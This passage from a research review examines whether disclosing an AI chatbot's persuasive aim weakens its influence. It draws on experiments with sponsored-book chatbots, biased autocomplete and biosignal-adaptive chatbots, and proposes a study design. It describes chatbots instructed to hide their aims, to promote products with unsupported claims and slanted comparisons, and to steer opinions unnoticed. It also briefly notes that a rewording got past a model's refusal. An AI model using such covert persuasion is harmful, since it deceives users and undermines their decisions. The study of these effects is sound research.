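The neutral chatbot is the fairest baseline because it differed from the persuasive one mainly in its instructions. Persuasion raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points without disclosure and by 28.7 points with it. The survival ratio is about 0.83, with a rough 95 per cent interval from 0.65 to 1.02. The warning and labels may have weakened the influence somewhat or not at all, but almost certainly not as much as DISARM's flags did.

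The comparison between warned and unwarned shoppers is a little weaker than it looks because the researchers did not randomly assign the warning. The unwarned groups took part in January 2026 and the warned group in February. But the researchers recruited all the groups from the same online panel under the same rules, and people's taste in books seems unlikely to have changed much in a few weeks.

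The influence that survived disclosure was not clearly good advice. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so the chatbot's promoting a book was no evidence that the book suited the shopper better than the other four. She might learn true and useful things about the sponsored book, but she would hear much less about the alternatives. When the chatbot persuaded without disclosure, it wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an ordinary one.

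Salvi and colleagues used three AI models to identify the tactics in each conversation. The persuasive chatbots connected sponsored books to the reader's tastes, praised them in superlatives, and made plausible claims about their reception that had no support in the catalogue. They described the other books flatly or with caveats. They rarely stated outright falsehoods. People were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot had talked down or neglected the other books. However, the chatbot chose its own tactics, so this does not prove that those tactics caused the choices.

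The labels showed shoppers which books the chatbot was promoting but not that it was underselling the others. A shopper could discount the praise for a sponsored thriller and still be misled by the warning that another thriller was slow to get going.

### Open persuasion beat hidden persuasion

The chatbot that tried to hide its persuasion was about 15 percentage points less effective than the one with warnings and labels. To avoid suspicion, the first chatbot had to give up some of its most useful methods. It tailored its pitch to the reader less often and described the other books more fully.

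Hiding an influence is therefore different from depending on secrecy. The experiment never disclosed the subtle chatbot's hidden aim during the shopping task, so we do not know how much the chatbot's influence depended on secrecy. A company might sell more with an open sales pitch than with a hidden one, even though people object more to the hidden one.

### Did shoppers notice the labels?

The detection figures come from two questions. After choosing a book, people said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations, and those who said yes picked out the books the system seemed to favour. The accuracy score is the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

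Even with labels, the average score was only 35.1 per cent. Most of the failures came from the initial question, where only 39.9 per cent of people reported bias. Accuracy in that group was 87.3 per cent, so people who noticed the steering could usually say what it favoured.

Shoppers could have seen that a book was sponsored, regarded this as ordinary advertising, and answered that the recommendations were not biased, so the result doesn't show that nearly two-thirds of them missed the labels. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments. Asking shoppers which books had carried a label would have distinguished those who missed the labels from those who saw them and considered them unimportant.

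### Autocomplete that takes sides

A writing tool can influence people without appearing to argue with them. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote about a public issue while an AI suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Williams-Ceci told PsyPost, in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, that people already encounter such suggestions in services like Gmail and Google Docs.

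Participants' opinions moved towards the AI's side, both in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards. The shift was about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most participants did not realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them.

Warning people about possible bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. If the warnings truly made no difference, the survival ratio would be 1, though a modest reduction could have gone undetected. Either way, the results look much more like the bookshop's than DISARM's.

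Scientific American reports that opinions shifted even among people who used none of the AI's suggested text. The information in the suggestions did not fully explain the shift either. Perhaps a suggestion that appears while someone is deciding what to write brings to mind reasons for one side and crowds out reasons for the other, much as a preselected option leads people to think of reasons for keeping it.

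If that is what happened, a general warning would be hard to use. Someone who knows that the suggestions may be biased still has to notice which ones lean against her own view, and by then she has read them. Most participants found nothing to correct. A specific warning, such as "these suggestions argue against the death penalty," might have worked better because people would have known which way to adjust.

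### Learning about the steering afterwards

The bookshop experiment also tested what people did after debriefing. After picking a book, they could keep it or take $1 in cash. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

Before the debriefing, 37.6 per cent of people who had used the undisclosed persuasive chatbot kept their book, compared with 33.1 per cent of those who had used the search page. Afterwards, the figures were 32.4 and 31.8 per cent. The share fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasive versions, including the one whose shoppers had already seen a warning and labels. Those shoppers evidently learned something new from the debriefing, or came to care more about what they already knew.

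Salvi and colleagues take the small drop as a sign that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. Most people in the undisclosed group who had first kept their book stood by that choice, but about one in six (26 of about 152) switched to cash.

But the choice was a poor test of whether the steering had survived. People could not swap the sponsored book for one they might have preferred, so keeping it showed only that they valued it at more than a dollar. Suppose a reader would have valued her original pick at $6, and the chatbot talked her into a book she values at $3. She would keep that book before and after the debriefing, even though the steering left her with a book worth $3 less to her.

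The figures also combine people who had chosen sponsored books with people who had not. In the undisclosed group, almost two in five had resisted the chatbot, and the debriefing gave them little reason to change their minds. Finally, persuasion had not reliably changed how many people kept their book, so there is no reliable effect from which to calculate a survival ratio. Letting people choose again from the whole catalogue would have been a better test.

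DISARM also debriefed its participants about the chatbot's hidden incentive and then asked them to judge the advice again. Both groups judged it more harshly than before. On three of the five questions, the change was larger among people who had seen no flags. But they still judged the advice more mildly than the flagged group on all five questions, by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations, although both groups now knew about the incentive. People who learn about steering while it is happening may judge the advice more harshly than people who learn about it later. But the flagged group had also seen far more detailed evidence, which could explain the gap equally well.

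Participants did not rate the original statement again after this debriefing, so the experiment did not measure how much of the 15.3-point shift a late disclosure would have undone. In the autocomplete study, the shift remained when participants were warned after writing. In the end-of-life experiment, defaults also kept much of their effect when people learned about them only afterwards.

### A chatbot that could sense people's reactions

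Disclosure can also change what people say about a persuader more than it changes their opinions. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people in virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their views. In two of these, one in each half of the session, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state of mind and adapt its tone. The researchers did not tell participants that the chatbot could read these signals until halfway through.

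Before the disclosure, people rated the sensing chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive than the same chatbot without the data, on a seven-point scale. Afterwards, its advantage was 0.33 points. The survival ratio for these ratings is about 0.23, almost the same as for DISARM.

However, across the whole session, people's opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had their data, and this advantage did not clearly shrink after the disclosure. A researcher who asked only how persuasive the chatbot seemed would have concluded that disclosure removed most of its influence.

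With 24 people, though, the study could easily have missed a real drop in influence. The order of the conversations could also have affected the later ratings. The average rating rose slightly between the first two conversations and then dropped suddenly after the disclosure, so gradual fatigue is a less likely explanation, but other order effects are still possible.

Some participants could not connect what they had learned to what the chatbot was doing. One said, "I knew it was using my biosignal," but could not tell how during the chat. The disclosure covered the data the chatbot used but gave people no way to recognise an adapted sentence.

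### Why did the results differ?

The experiments disclosed different things, and the differences fit the results fairly well.

| Experiment | What people learned | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | The tactic and hidden incentive in each flagged reply | From the third reply | Survival ratio about 0.22 |
| Salvi and colleagues | That the chatbot promoted some books, and which ones | Before and during shopping | Survival ratio about 0.83 |
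| Autocomplete study | That the AI might be biased | Before or after writing | No reduction found |
| *Sensed but Not Told* | That the chatbot could read body signals | Halfway through | Lower ratings, no clear change in opinion shifts |

A specific disclosure gives people something to correct. DISARM highlighted a phrase and explained how it might be influencing the reader, while the autocomplete warning left people to find the bias for themselves. The bookshop labels fell in between, since they identified the promoted books but not the tactics. This explanation also fits the AI Watchdog results, in which alerts about particular messages worked better than a briefing beforehand.

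However, specificity cannot be the whole explanation. In the political experiments, people could see for themselves which side the chatbot was on, and a general warning worked almost as well as one that also named the side. Specific information may matter most when the steering is hard to spot.

People may also have understood some disclosures better than others. DISARM interrupted the conversation and explained its features, and people's ratings of the chatbot changed a lot. Fewer than half the shoppers with labels reported any bias. But the studies each measured understanding differently, and people can notice a warning without believing it. DiGiuseppe and Robison checked more directly in their experiment on political bias by asking participants after the conversation how biased they thought ChatGPT was and in which direction. A similar question in the bookshop study could have shown whether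 people thought the chatbot's advice was slanted or merely knew that some books carried a label.

The shoppers may also have had little reason to resist. Their sponsored book came from the same set of relevant results as the others, cost them nothing, and was probably about as enjoyable. Someone who learned that a chatbot was steering her towards risky financial decisions had much more to lose by going along with it. The same label might have had a larger effect on people choosing a pension or a medical treatment.

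If the stakes explain the difference, the survival ratio partly measures whether people object to the influence's goal, as it seemed to with disclosed defaults. The bookshop chatbot would score better than DISARM's chatbot because its goal was harmless, even though both concealed their aims and used slanted descriptions or emotional pressure. To test this, researchers would have to give a harmful adviser and a harmless one the same tactics and disclose those tactics in the same words.

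## Why does disclosure weaken a sound argument?

Disclosure leaves an argument's words unchanged, but it can make even a sound argument less persuasive. The British chatbot lost half its influence when people saw its aim and instructions, although nearly all of its factual claims were accurate. People may have discounted the evidence because an advocate had selected it, or they may have examined the argument more closely. They may also have resented the pressure, or given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

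### Evidence selected by an advocate

A true statement can be strong or weak evidence, depending on why the speaker chose to make it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on rationality, illustrates this in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a biased coin that is equally likely to favour heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. How confident should you be that the coin favours heads?

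Yudkowsky answers that the probability could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If he had decided beforehand to report those three flips, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and the probability is 89 per cent. If he always reports three heads when he has at least three, he could do so 99.7 per cent of the time with a coin that favours heads and 70 per cent of the time with one that favours tails, so the probability is only 59 per cent. If he reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6 per cent.

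The same reasoning applies to arguments. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that lower speed limits reduce accidents. A man tells her about a town where accidents fell sharply after it lowered its limit, and she assumes it is the only town he looked at. Suppose a town has an 80 per cent chance of such a fall if lower limits work, and a 20 per cent chance if they don't. The fall is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so her odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, and she now thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the claim is true.

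She then learns that he works for a campaign for lower limits and searched three towns for a good example. If lower limits work, he was almost certain to find one. If they don't, he had about an even chance, because he had three tries. His example is therefore only about twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so she should be 67 per cent confident in the claim. The shift in her belief has fallen from 30 points to about 17, a survival ratio of 0.56, although he said nothing false and she reasoned correctly.

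The ratio would be lower if he had searched more towns. With ten to choose from, he would have found a good example 89 per cent of the time even if lower limits did nothing, so her belief should rise only to 53 per cent. A weak argument from an advocate can also count against the claim. If he searched three towns and none showed a sharp fall, that result is 64 times more likely if lower limits don't work than if they do, and her belief should drop below 2 per cent.

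People may be right to give a chatbot's arguments much less weight because it can argue for almost anything. In the British experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had the same model promote 27 policies that leaned Conservative and 23 that leaned Labour. In test runs, the model refused to argue for a flat tax half the time, but it complied every time after they slightly reworded the proposal. The fact that such a chatbot can argue for a policy is hardly evidence for the policy, though people can still learn from how good the argument is.

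Discounting an argument because of a disclosure is reasonable only up to a point. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky points out that if a listener can follow a whole technical argument and check its references, it hardly matters whether a famous geologist or a teenage delinquent presented it. The speaker still matters a little, because an expert is more likely to know of evidence on the other side. Disclosure should therefore weaken a list of studies much more than a mathematical proof, on which it should have almost no effect.

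Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as selective. People who care enough about an issue to be annoyed by an argument probably already know the best points on their own side, so they have no reason to suspect the speaker of hiding others. If people discount arguments rationally, newcomers to a topic should discount them more than people who know it well.

Learning that an advocate is about to speak should not change anyone's mind by itself. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined the advocate being struck by lightning before giving any reasons. The listener's opinion would then stay about the same. Rational discounting therefore cannot explain why people in the older forewarning experiments changed their opinions before they heard the message.

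Yudkowsky added in the same discussion that belief should rise while an advocate keeps producing good points and drop sharply when he stops, because he has evidently run out. The British participants would not have seen the chatbot run out of points, because they could end the chat themselves after two rounds, when it could probably have produced more.

### Closer scrutiny

Disclosure may also make people think harder about the argument. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) distinguishes a central route to persuasion, in which people weigh the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. A warning of persuasive intent can affect both how much people think about a message and whether their thoughts favor or oppose it.

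If people examine a message objectively, they should notice the merits of a strong argument and the flaws in a weak one. Disclosure would then give a ratio above 1 for strong arguments and below 1 for weak ones, which is what the publicity test needs. If people only look for objections, both kinds of argument should lose influence. Closer scrutiny can therefore explain a sound argument's loss of influence only if the scrutiny is biased.

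The British participants who saw the chatbot's aim did more counterarguing, but this does not show whether they were biased. All three questions on the counterarguing scale were about finding fault, such as whether people had thought of contradictory information. Nobody asked whether they had also looked for strengths in the chatbot's case.

An influence can also survive close scrutiny without being a good reason. Petty and Cacioppo treat any information as an argument if it bears on what a person considers important about the subject. They describe a cigarette advertisement that shows a couple riding through the mountains. For teenagers who smoke to impress their friends, the rugged image may be the information they want, so thinking carefully about the advertisement could make it more persuasive.

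Petty and Cacioppo also expect opinions to last longer when people have thought about the arguments. Chaiken (1980) found support for a similar prediction, that opinion changes based on a message's content outlast those based on its source. The survival ratio could therefore rise over time. Suppose a chatbot moves unwarned people by 12 points, largely because it sounds authoritative, and warned people by 6 points, because they have checked its reasoning. If after a month the shifts shrink to 6 points for the unwarned group and 5 for the warned group, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.83.

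### Resistance to pressure

If reactance explains the lost influence, people are resisting the attempt to push them, so strong and weak arguments alike should lose influence. People should also become angrier, and they might even move away from the position or turn against the speaker. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019), a review of health messages, describes reactance as a combination of anger and negative thoughts that follows a perceived threat to freedom. Researchers also measure the perceived threat, because a message can annoy people for unrelated reasons such as bad grammar.

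Wood and Quinn found that the content of a warning made little difference in the older forewarning experiments, which was already a reason to doubt this explanation.

Negative thoughts are part of both reactance and scrutiny, so counterarguing cannot distinguish the two, but anger can help. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked whether people felt irritated, angry, aggravated or annoyed, the four feelings in the standard reactance measure. Anger hardly rose, which makes reactance an unlikely main explanation. The researchers did not ask whether people felt that the chatbot threatened their freedom, so some reactance is still possible.

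Reactance also seems too weak to halve an effect by itself. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports a meta-analysis of 35 studies with 10,658 people, in which reactance reduced persuasion relatively weakly. Those studies tested health messages with forceful words such as "must", and their results varied widely, so they are only loosely comparable to a chatbot citing research.

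I expect an argument to regain some of the influence it lost to reactance as people calm down, especially if they remember the evidence. Rational discounting should last as long as people remember that the speaker was an advocate.

### Answering for the researcher

Disclosure may also affect the answers participants give without affecting their opinions. Someone who reads that a chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion" may guess that the study is about resisting AI, and report a smaller shift to be helpful or to avoid looking gullible. Another participant may guess that the researchers want the chatbot to succeed, and report a larger shift.

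If disclosure weakens an argument because participants guess how they are supposed to respond, it should affect strong and weak arguments equally, since those guesses don't depend on the argument's quality. Anger should rise only if participants think they are supposed to be angry. The effect of disclosure should disappear if someone asks for their opinion weeks later in a survey that seems unrelated.

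Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinions straight after the chat, in the same survey, so they cannot rule out this explanation. People who saw the chatbot's aim expressed more disagreement during the conversation, before giving their final opinion, but a participant who had decided to play the sceptic would probably have done that too.

| Explanation | Strong argument | Weak argument | Anger | Later measurement |
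|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational discounting | Loses influence unless people can check all of it | Loses influence and may backfire | No rise | Loss lasts while people remember the speaker's aim |
| Objective scrutiny | Gains influence | Loses influence | No rise | Remaining influence lasts longer |
| Biased scrutiny | Loses influence | Loses influence | Little or no rise | Loss probably lasts |
| Reactance | Loses influence | Loses influence | Rises | Influence may partly return |
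| Answering for the researcher | Depends on what people think the researcher wants | Same as for a strong argument | Rises only if people think it should | Difference disappears in an unrelated survey |

The British results fit rational discounting and biased scrutiny best, but the experiment used only one style of argument and measured opinions only once. Several of these processes could also have occurred in the same person.

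### Was concealment the manipulative part?

Even if rational discounting explains the whole loss, it is unclear what we can conclude about the campaigner from the ratio of 0.56 in the speed-limit example. On one reading, the test wrongly rejects an honest argument, because a cut-off of 0.6 would classify him as a manipulator even though his example was true and was real evidence for his claim.

On the other reading, he manipulated her by hiding his aim. The woman reached 80 per cent only because she mistook an advocate for someone reporting the one town he had looked at. About 17 points of her shift came from the evidence, and the other 13 came from that mistake. Disclosure removed only those 13 points, so the test worked. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr lean towards this reading, citing Carroll and colleagues and Robert Noggle for the view that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose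 is concealed.

This reading does not depend on defining manipulation as hidden influence. The campaigner made the woman's reasoning worse by hiding his aim, which she needed to know to weigh his evidence.

To test both readings, suppose he had worn a campaign badge from the start and she knew how campaigners choose examples. She would have discounted his example immediately and reached 67 per cent. Telling her his aim would then change nothing, and the ratio would be 1. This fits the second reading, because he had concealed nothing. It also supports the first reading's objection to the test, because the badge raised the ratio from 0.56 to 1 without improving his evidence.

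The badge would also protect a dishonest speaker. Everyone knows that a car salesman wants to sell cars, so announcing his aim would not make a deadline he had invented less persuasive. Disclosing an aim can remove only the influence that came from people not knowing it.

The second reading is also hard to accept when the speaker never meant to hide anything. A doctor might recommend a vaccine without thinking to mention that she hopes the patient will get it. If the patient had assumed she was neutral, learning of her hope could reduce her influence as much as exposure reduced the campaigner's, but it seems harsh to call her a manipulator.

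The British chatbot had instructions to conceal its aim, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr partly revealed it by presenting the conversation as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy".

Some of the influence may therefore have been lost because people learned about the concealment. Those who saw the chatbot's instructions felt slightly more deceived than those who saw only the AI label (2.02 against 1.74 on a seven-point scale). Suppose an openly partisan chatbot would have raised support by 9 points. Concealment would then have added 3.6 points to reach the 12.6 in the experiment. Disclosure would have removed those 3.6 points and, because people discovered the concealment, another 2.7, leaving 6.3. That extra loss could be reasonable, since a speaker who hides an aim may be hiding evidence too.

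I think the second reading is right about the instruction to conceal, but it does not make the survival ratio a valid test of arguments. If that reading is correct, the ratio mainly measures how wrong people were about the speaker.

### A prosecutor with nothing to hide

Influence can also survive, and still serve the persuader, when people know exactly how someone is trying to influence them. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty.

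The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report everything he finds. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and that he did so to get convictions. She would acquit all defendants if she had no evidence, and convict 30 per cent of them if the investigation always revealed the truth.

The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, he designs the investigation so that it points to guilt for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. It clears the other 40.

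When the investigation clears someone, the judge knows the person is innocent and acquits. When it points to guilt, she knows the person is one of 60, half of whom are guilty. At exactly 50 per cent she has no preference between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent. If the prosecutor implicated even one more innocent person, the people implicated would be more likely to be innocent than guilty, and she would acquit everyone.

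The strategy works because she convicts only if she thinks a defendant is at least 50 per cent likely to be guilty. Clearing 40 defendants lowers her belief in their guilt from 30 per cent to zero, but this loses the prosecutor no convictions, since she would have acquitted them anyway. It also raises her belief in the others' guilt to 50 per cent, just enough for her to convict.

How much of this influence survives disclosure depends on what we measure. If the judge had not known about the design and had believed every report, she would have been certain of guilt in the same 60 cases and convicted in all of them. Telling her about the design lowers her belief in guilt in those cases from 100 to 50 per cent but changes no verdicts, so the survival ratio for verdicts is 1. But her average belief in guilt across all 100 cases falls from 60 to 30 per cent, the same as with no investigation,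 so the survival ratio for average belief is 0.

When rational people know a persuader's strategy, the evidence may make them more confident in some cases and less in others, but on average their beliefs stay the same. Their decisions can still shift in the persuader's favour. Researchers who measure only average opinions could therefore miss an influence that changes how people vote or what they buy.

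The example depends on the prosecutor reporting his results honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic in some settings, such as when tobacco companies commission outside studies of smoking. The companies can limit how precise the studies are but may find it costly to suppress the results.

### Is the prosecutor manipulating the judge?

The prosecutor passes the publicity test because he hides neither his aim nor his method. He also does not seem to manipulate the judge under the working definition, because he gives her accurate evidence and she reasons about it correctly. Kamenica (2019) calls this kind of influence persuasion, which means changing people's behaviour by giving them information when they understand how it was generated.

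But the prosecutor could count as a manipulator on Klenk's account. He chose the investigation because it produces convictions, and didn't care whether it would show the judge good reasons to convict.

The investigation harms some innocent people and does not help the judge by her own standard. She considers wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions equally bad. Without the investigation, she would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100, wrongly freeing 30 guilty people. With it, she convicts those 30 and acquits 40 innocent people, so she is again right in 70 cases, but she wrongly convicts the other 30 innocent people.

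Knowing the prosecutor's strategy does not give the judge the evidence he chose not to collect. She would do better if she could credibly refuse to convict anyone unless she was at least 90 per cent sure. The prosecutor would then need an investigation that implicated only about 3 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones, and she would be right in about 97 cases. He would still get more convictions than if he revealed the whole truth. Robertson finds that a prosecutor can gain even when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, as long as he does not underestimate her aversion. If he planned for a judge who convicts at 50 per cent and faced one who insists on 90, she would acquit everyone.

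Researchers may be able to detect this kind of influence without disclosing anything. In *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, Mensch (2025) identifies the patterns of choices consistent with such influence, assuming an analyst knows what the decision maker wants and how her choices vary with the facts. In the courtroom example, the analyst would see that the judge never acquits a guilty person, but that half the people she convicts are innocent. That pattern could reveal that someone had designed the evidence to get convictions, but whether doing so was manipulation would still be a moral question.

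## What experiment could tell manipulation from persuasion?

The AI experiments show the opposite of the pattern that the publicity test needs. A chatbot that promoted randomly chosen books kept most of its influence after disclosure, while a political chatbot that relied on mostly accurate facts lost half of its influence.

| Experiment | How the AI influenced people | What counts as no influence | Survival ratio | Rough 95% interval |
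|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Mostly accurate facts for one side | Each person's first rating | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| Orchinik and Rand | Political arguments, some factual and some emotional | Each person's first rating | 0.52 | 0.40 to 0.63 |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Flattery and pressure towards harmful choices | Each person's first rating | 0.22 | 0.02 to 0.41 |
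| Salvi and colleagues | A slanted sales pitch | Choosing a sponsored book 20% of the time, as chance would predict | 0.86 | 0.71 to 1.02 |
| Autocomplete study | One-sided writing suggestions | Writing without suggestions | No significant reduction | Unknown |

Suppose a regulator accepted only influence with a ratio of at least 0.7. The bookshop's sales pitch would pass, and apparently so would the biased autocomplete, but the British chatbot's facts would fail. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 would let the facts through, but no cut-off can accept the facts and reject the sales pitch.

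The order might change in a fairer comparison, because these ratios do not all measure the same thing. The disclosures ranged from a general caution to tags on individual replies, and the researchers measured influence in different ways. A rating can show a small loss of influence, but a choice changes only if the loss is large enough to change which option the person prefers. If a sales pitch makes a shopper strongly prefer one book and a label reduces this to a slight preference, she still picks the same book. The bookshop's ratio could therefore be close to 1 even if the labels made people's preferences much weaker.

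The method of averaging matters too. Orchinik and Rand's ratio of 0.52 comes from averaging percentage reductions. Dividing their combined reduction of 2.1 points by the average unwarned shift of 8.4 points, then subtracting the result from 1, would give a ratio of about 0.75. The two averages weight the topics differently, so 0.75 is not a better estimate. But with a cut-off of 0.7, the same data could pass or fail depending on which average the researchers used.

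### Movement that would have happened anyway

Every participant in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment talked to a persuasive chatbot, so some of the movement in each group (12.6 points without disclosure and 6.3 with it) could have been drift. If 2 points in each group were drift, the chatbot's effects were 10.6 and 4.3 points, and the survival ratio is 0.41 (4.3 ÷ 10.6) instead of 0.50. If 4 points were drift, the ratio is 0.27.

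In the British experiment, the drift of extreme answers towards the middle should roughly cancel out, because starting attitudes averaged 50 out of 100 and the chatbot promoted its policy to both supporters and opponents. But people's ratings could still have risen because they spent several minutes thinking about a policy or wanted to be agreeable.

Drift is a bigger concern for DISARM, whose participants started at only about 36 out of 100 on average. Subtracting 2 points of drift from each group's movement lowers the ratio from 0.22 to 0.10. If the flagged group's entire 3.3-point movement was drift, the flags removed all of the chatbot's influence.

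To measure drift, researchers can have another group discuss the same topic with the same model for about as long. In this group, the model would answer questions without taking sides. Researchers would then subtract this group's average change from the change in the other groups.

The autocomplete study came closer to this. According to PsyPost, the researchers measured opinions weeks before the writing task in their second experiment, and the control group's opinions did not shift. Drift is therefore unlikely to explain why people who used the biased suggestions moved towards the AI's position.

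### Crossing disclosure with content

Subtracting drift gives a more accurate ratio, but a low ratio could still come from general suspicion. Researchers have to test manipulation and good argument in the same experiment to find out whether disclosure weakens manipulation more.

Suppose a chatbot tries to persuade people that their town should close its main shopping street to cars. It tells half the participants what happened to trade and air quality in similar towns, including those where the change went badly. It gives the other half no evidence and keeps telling them that opposing the plan would be selfish. Half of each group reads a disclosure before the conversation, which makes four groups.

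The sound version should include the unfavourable results, so that people who learn the chatbot's aim have less reason to discount its evidence.

Both disclosures would state the chatbot's aim in the same words and describe its method in equally plain terms, such as "it will describe studies of other towns" or "it will try to make you feel guilty". Neither would call the method manipulative, because people might react to the word itself.

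The following invented results include a group that had a neutral conversation.

| Conversation | Change without disclosure | Change with disclosure | Reduction | Ratio after subtracting drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 points | Not tested | | |
| Sound argument | 12 points | 10 points | 2 points | 0.8 |
| Guilt | 12 points | 6 points | 6 points | 0.4 |

The most important result is the difference between the two reductions, which is 4 points here. Drift does not affect this difference, because the same 2 points of drift appear in all four persuasive conversations and cancel out when we subtract. A general wish to seem hard to persuade would also cancel out, provided it lowered everyone's answers by the same amount.

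If both kinds of conversation lost 6 points, disclosure would have made people more resistant but no more discerning. If the sound argument lost more than the guilt appeal, the publicity test would wrongly rank the argument as the more manipulative of the two.

The difference is easiest to interpret if the sound argument and the guilt are about equally persuasive without disclosure. Suppose that, after subtracting drift, the argument moved people by 12 points and the guilt by 6, and disclosure halved both. The argument would lose 6 points and the guilt 3, so the argument would look more fragile even though both ratios were 0.5. Researchers could avoid this by testing several versions of each beforehand and choosing a pair of similar strength. They should also report the ratios.

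### Checks on the disclosure

Any warning card might make people cautious. To measure this, some people in both the sound-argument and guilt conditions would read an irrelevant warning of the same length and design, for instance that the chatbot may be slow to reply. If the sound argument also lost 2 points after this warning, learning the chatbot's aim and method did not weaken the argument's effect any further.

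Researchers could also swap the disclosures, telling some people who were about to hear the sound argument that the chatbot would try to make them feel guilty. If the argument then lost as much influence as the guilt did, people would be responding to the description rather than to what the chatbot did. The swapped disclosure would deceive participants, so the researchers would have to correct it afterwards.

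A comprehension check would ask participants what the chatbot was trying to achieve and how. Keeping everyone in the main comparison is safer than dropping those who answer wrongly. Dropping them would undo the random assignment, because the people left in the disclosed groups might be more attentive than those in the other groups. Researchers could estimate separately how disclosure affected those who understood it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did something similar with people who remembered the disclosure.

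After the final rating, everyone would have a chance to revise it. Some of those who had received no disclosure would first learn the chatbot's aim and method, while others would revise without this information. The difference between the two groups' revisions would show how much influence a late disclosure can undo.

Finally, a survey a month later would ask for the same opinion among many others, so that people would not connect it with the experiment. By then, they might have forgotten the warning but still feel guilty, or forgotten the guilt but remember the evidence.

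### Earlier experiments with part of this design

Orchinik and Rand's first study is the closest precedent among the AI experiments. It varied both the warning and the style of argument, with roughly 500 participants in each of four groups.

The warning's average effect of 1.8 points had a standard error of about 0.55. The difference in its effect between the two styles would have a standard error about twice as large, or 1.1 points. Their study could therefore probably have detected the difference if the warning worked only on emotional appeals. But if the warning reduced emotional persuasion by 2.7 points and factual persuasion by 0.9, the study would have had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

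Another approach is to keep the information the same and change how people receive it, as the first autocomplete experiment did. Some participants read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, while others saw biased suggestions as they typed. The suggestions shifted opinions more than the list did. If a warning reduced the effect of the suggestions but not of the list, that would be good evidence that it counteracted something other than the information. The researchers did not make that comparison, because they used the list in their first experiment and tested warnings in their second.

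### How many people would it take?

The difference between the two reductions depends on four averages, each with its own random error, so estimating it takes a large sample. In the British experiment, people's final attitudes had a standard deviation of 19.39 points after adjusting for their starting attitudes and the policy they discussed. With *n* people in each of the four groups, the standard error of the difference is √(4 × 19.39² ÷ *n*).

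For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. If researchers want to detect a difference of 4 points, the number of people in each group is:

*n* = (4 × 19.39² × 2.8²) ÷ 4² ≈ 740

The four groups would need about 2,950 people in total. Detecting a 4-point reduction in just one kind of persuasion would take a quarter as many, in two groups of about 370. Adding a neutral group and two groups with an irrelevant warning would bring the total to about 5,200.

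Smaller differences quickly become expensive to detect. Halving the difference to 2 points quadruples the sample, to about 2,950 people per group.

These figures hold only if the 4-point difference is an average over everyone who receives the disclosure, including those who ignore it. If only 79 per cent of people remembered the disclosure, as in the British experiment, and the difference were 4 points among them and zero among the rest, the overall difference would be about 3.2 points. Each group would then need about 1,180 people. If a quarter of participants skipped the later survey, researchers would have to recruit a third more people to keep the same precision a month later.

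A large sample also cannot make up for testing only one tactic. Even if disclosure weakened an appeal to guilt more than it weakened evidence about car-free streets, it might not weaken false urgency or flattery. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with several tactics, sound arguments and topics before drawing conclusions about manipulation in general.

### Someone has to classify the messages first

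To run this experiment, researchers have to decide beforehand which conversations are legitimate persuasion and which are manipulation. They cannot use the survival ratio to decide, because the ratio would then separate the two groups by definition.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, offer definitions that could serve as an independent criterion. They describe rational persuasion much as Akbulut and colleagues do. They say an AI system manipulates if it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to undermine people's decision-making. They discuss covertness as a common feature of manipulation but leave it out of their definition, so the definition does not assume that manipulation must be secret.

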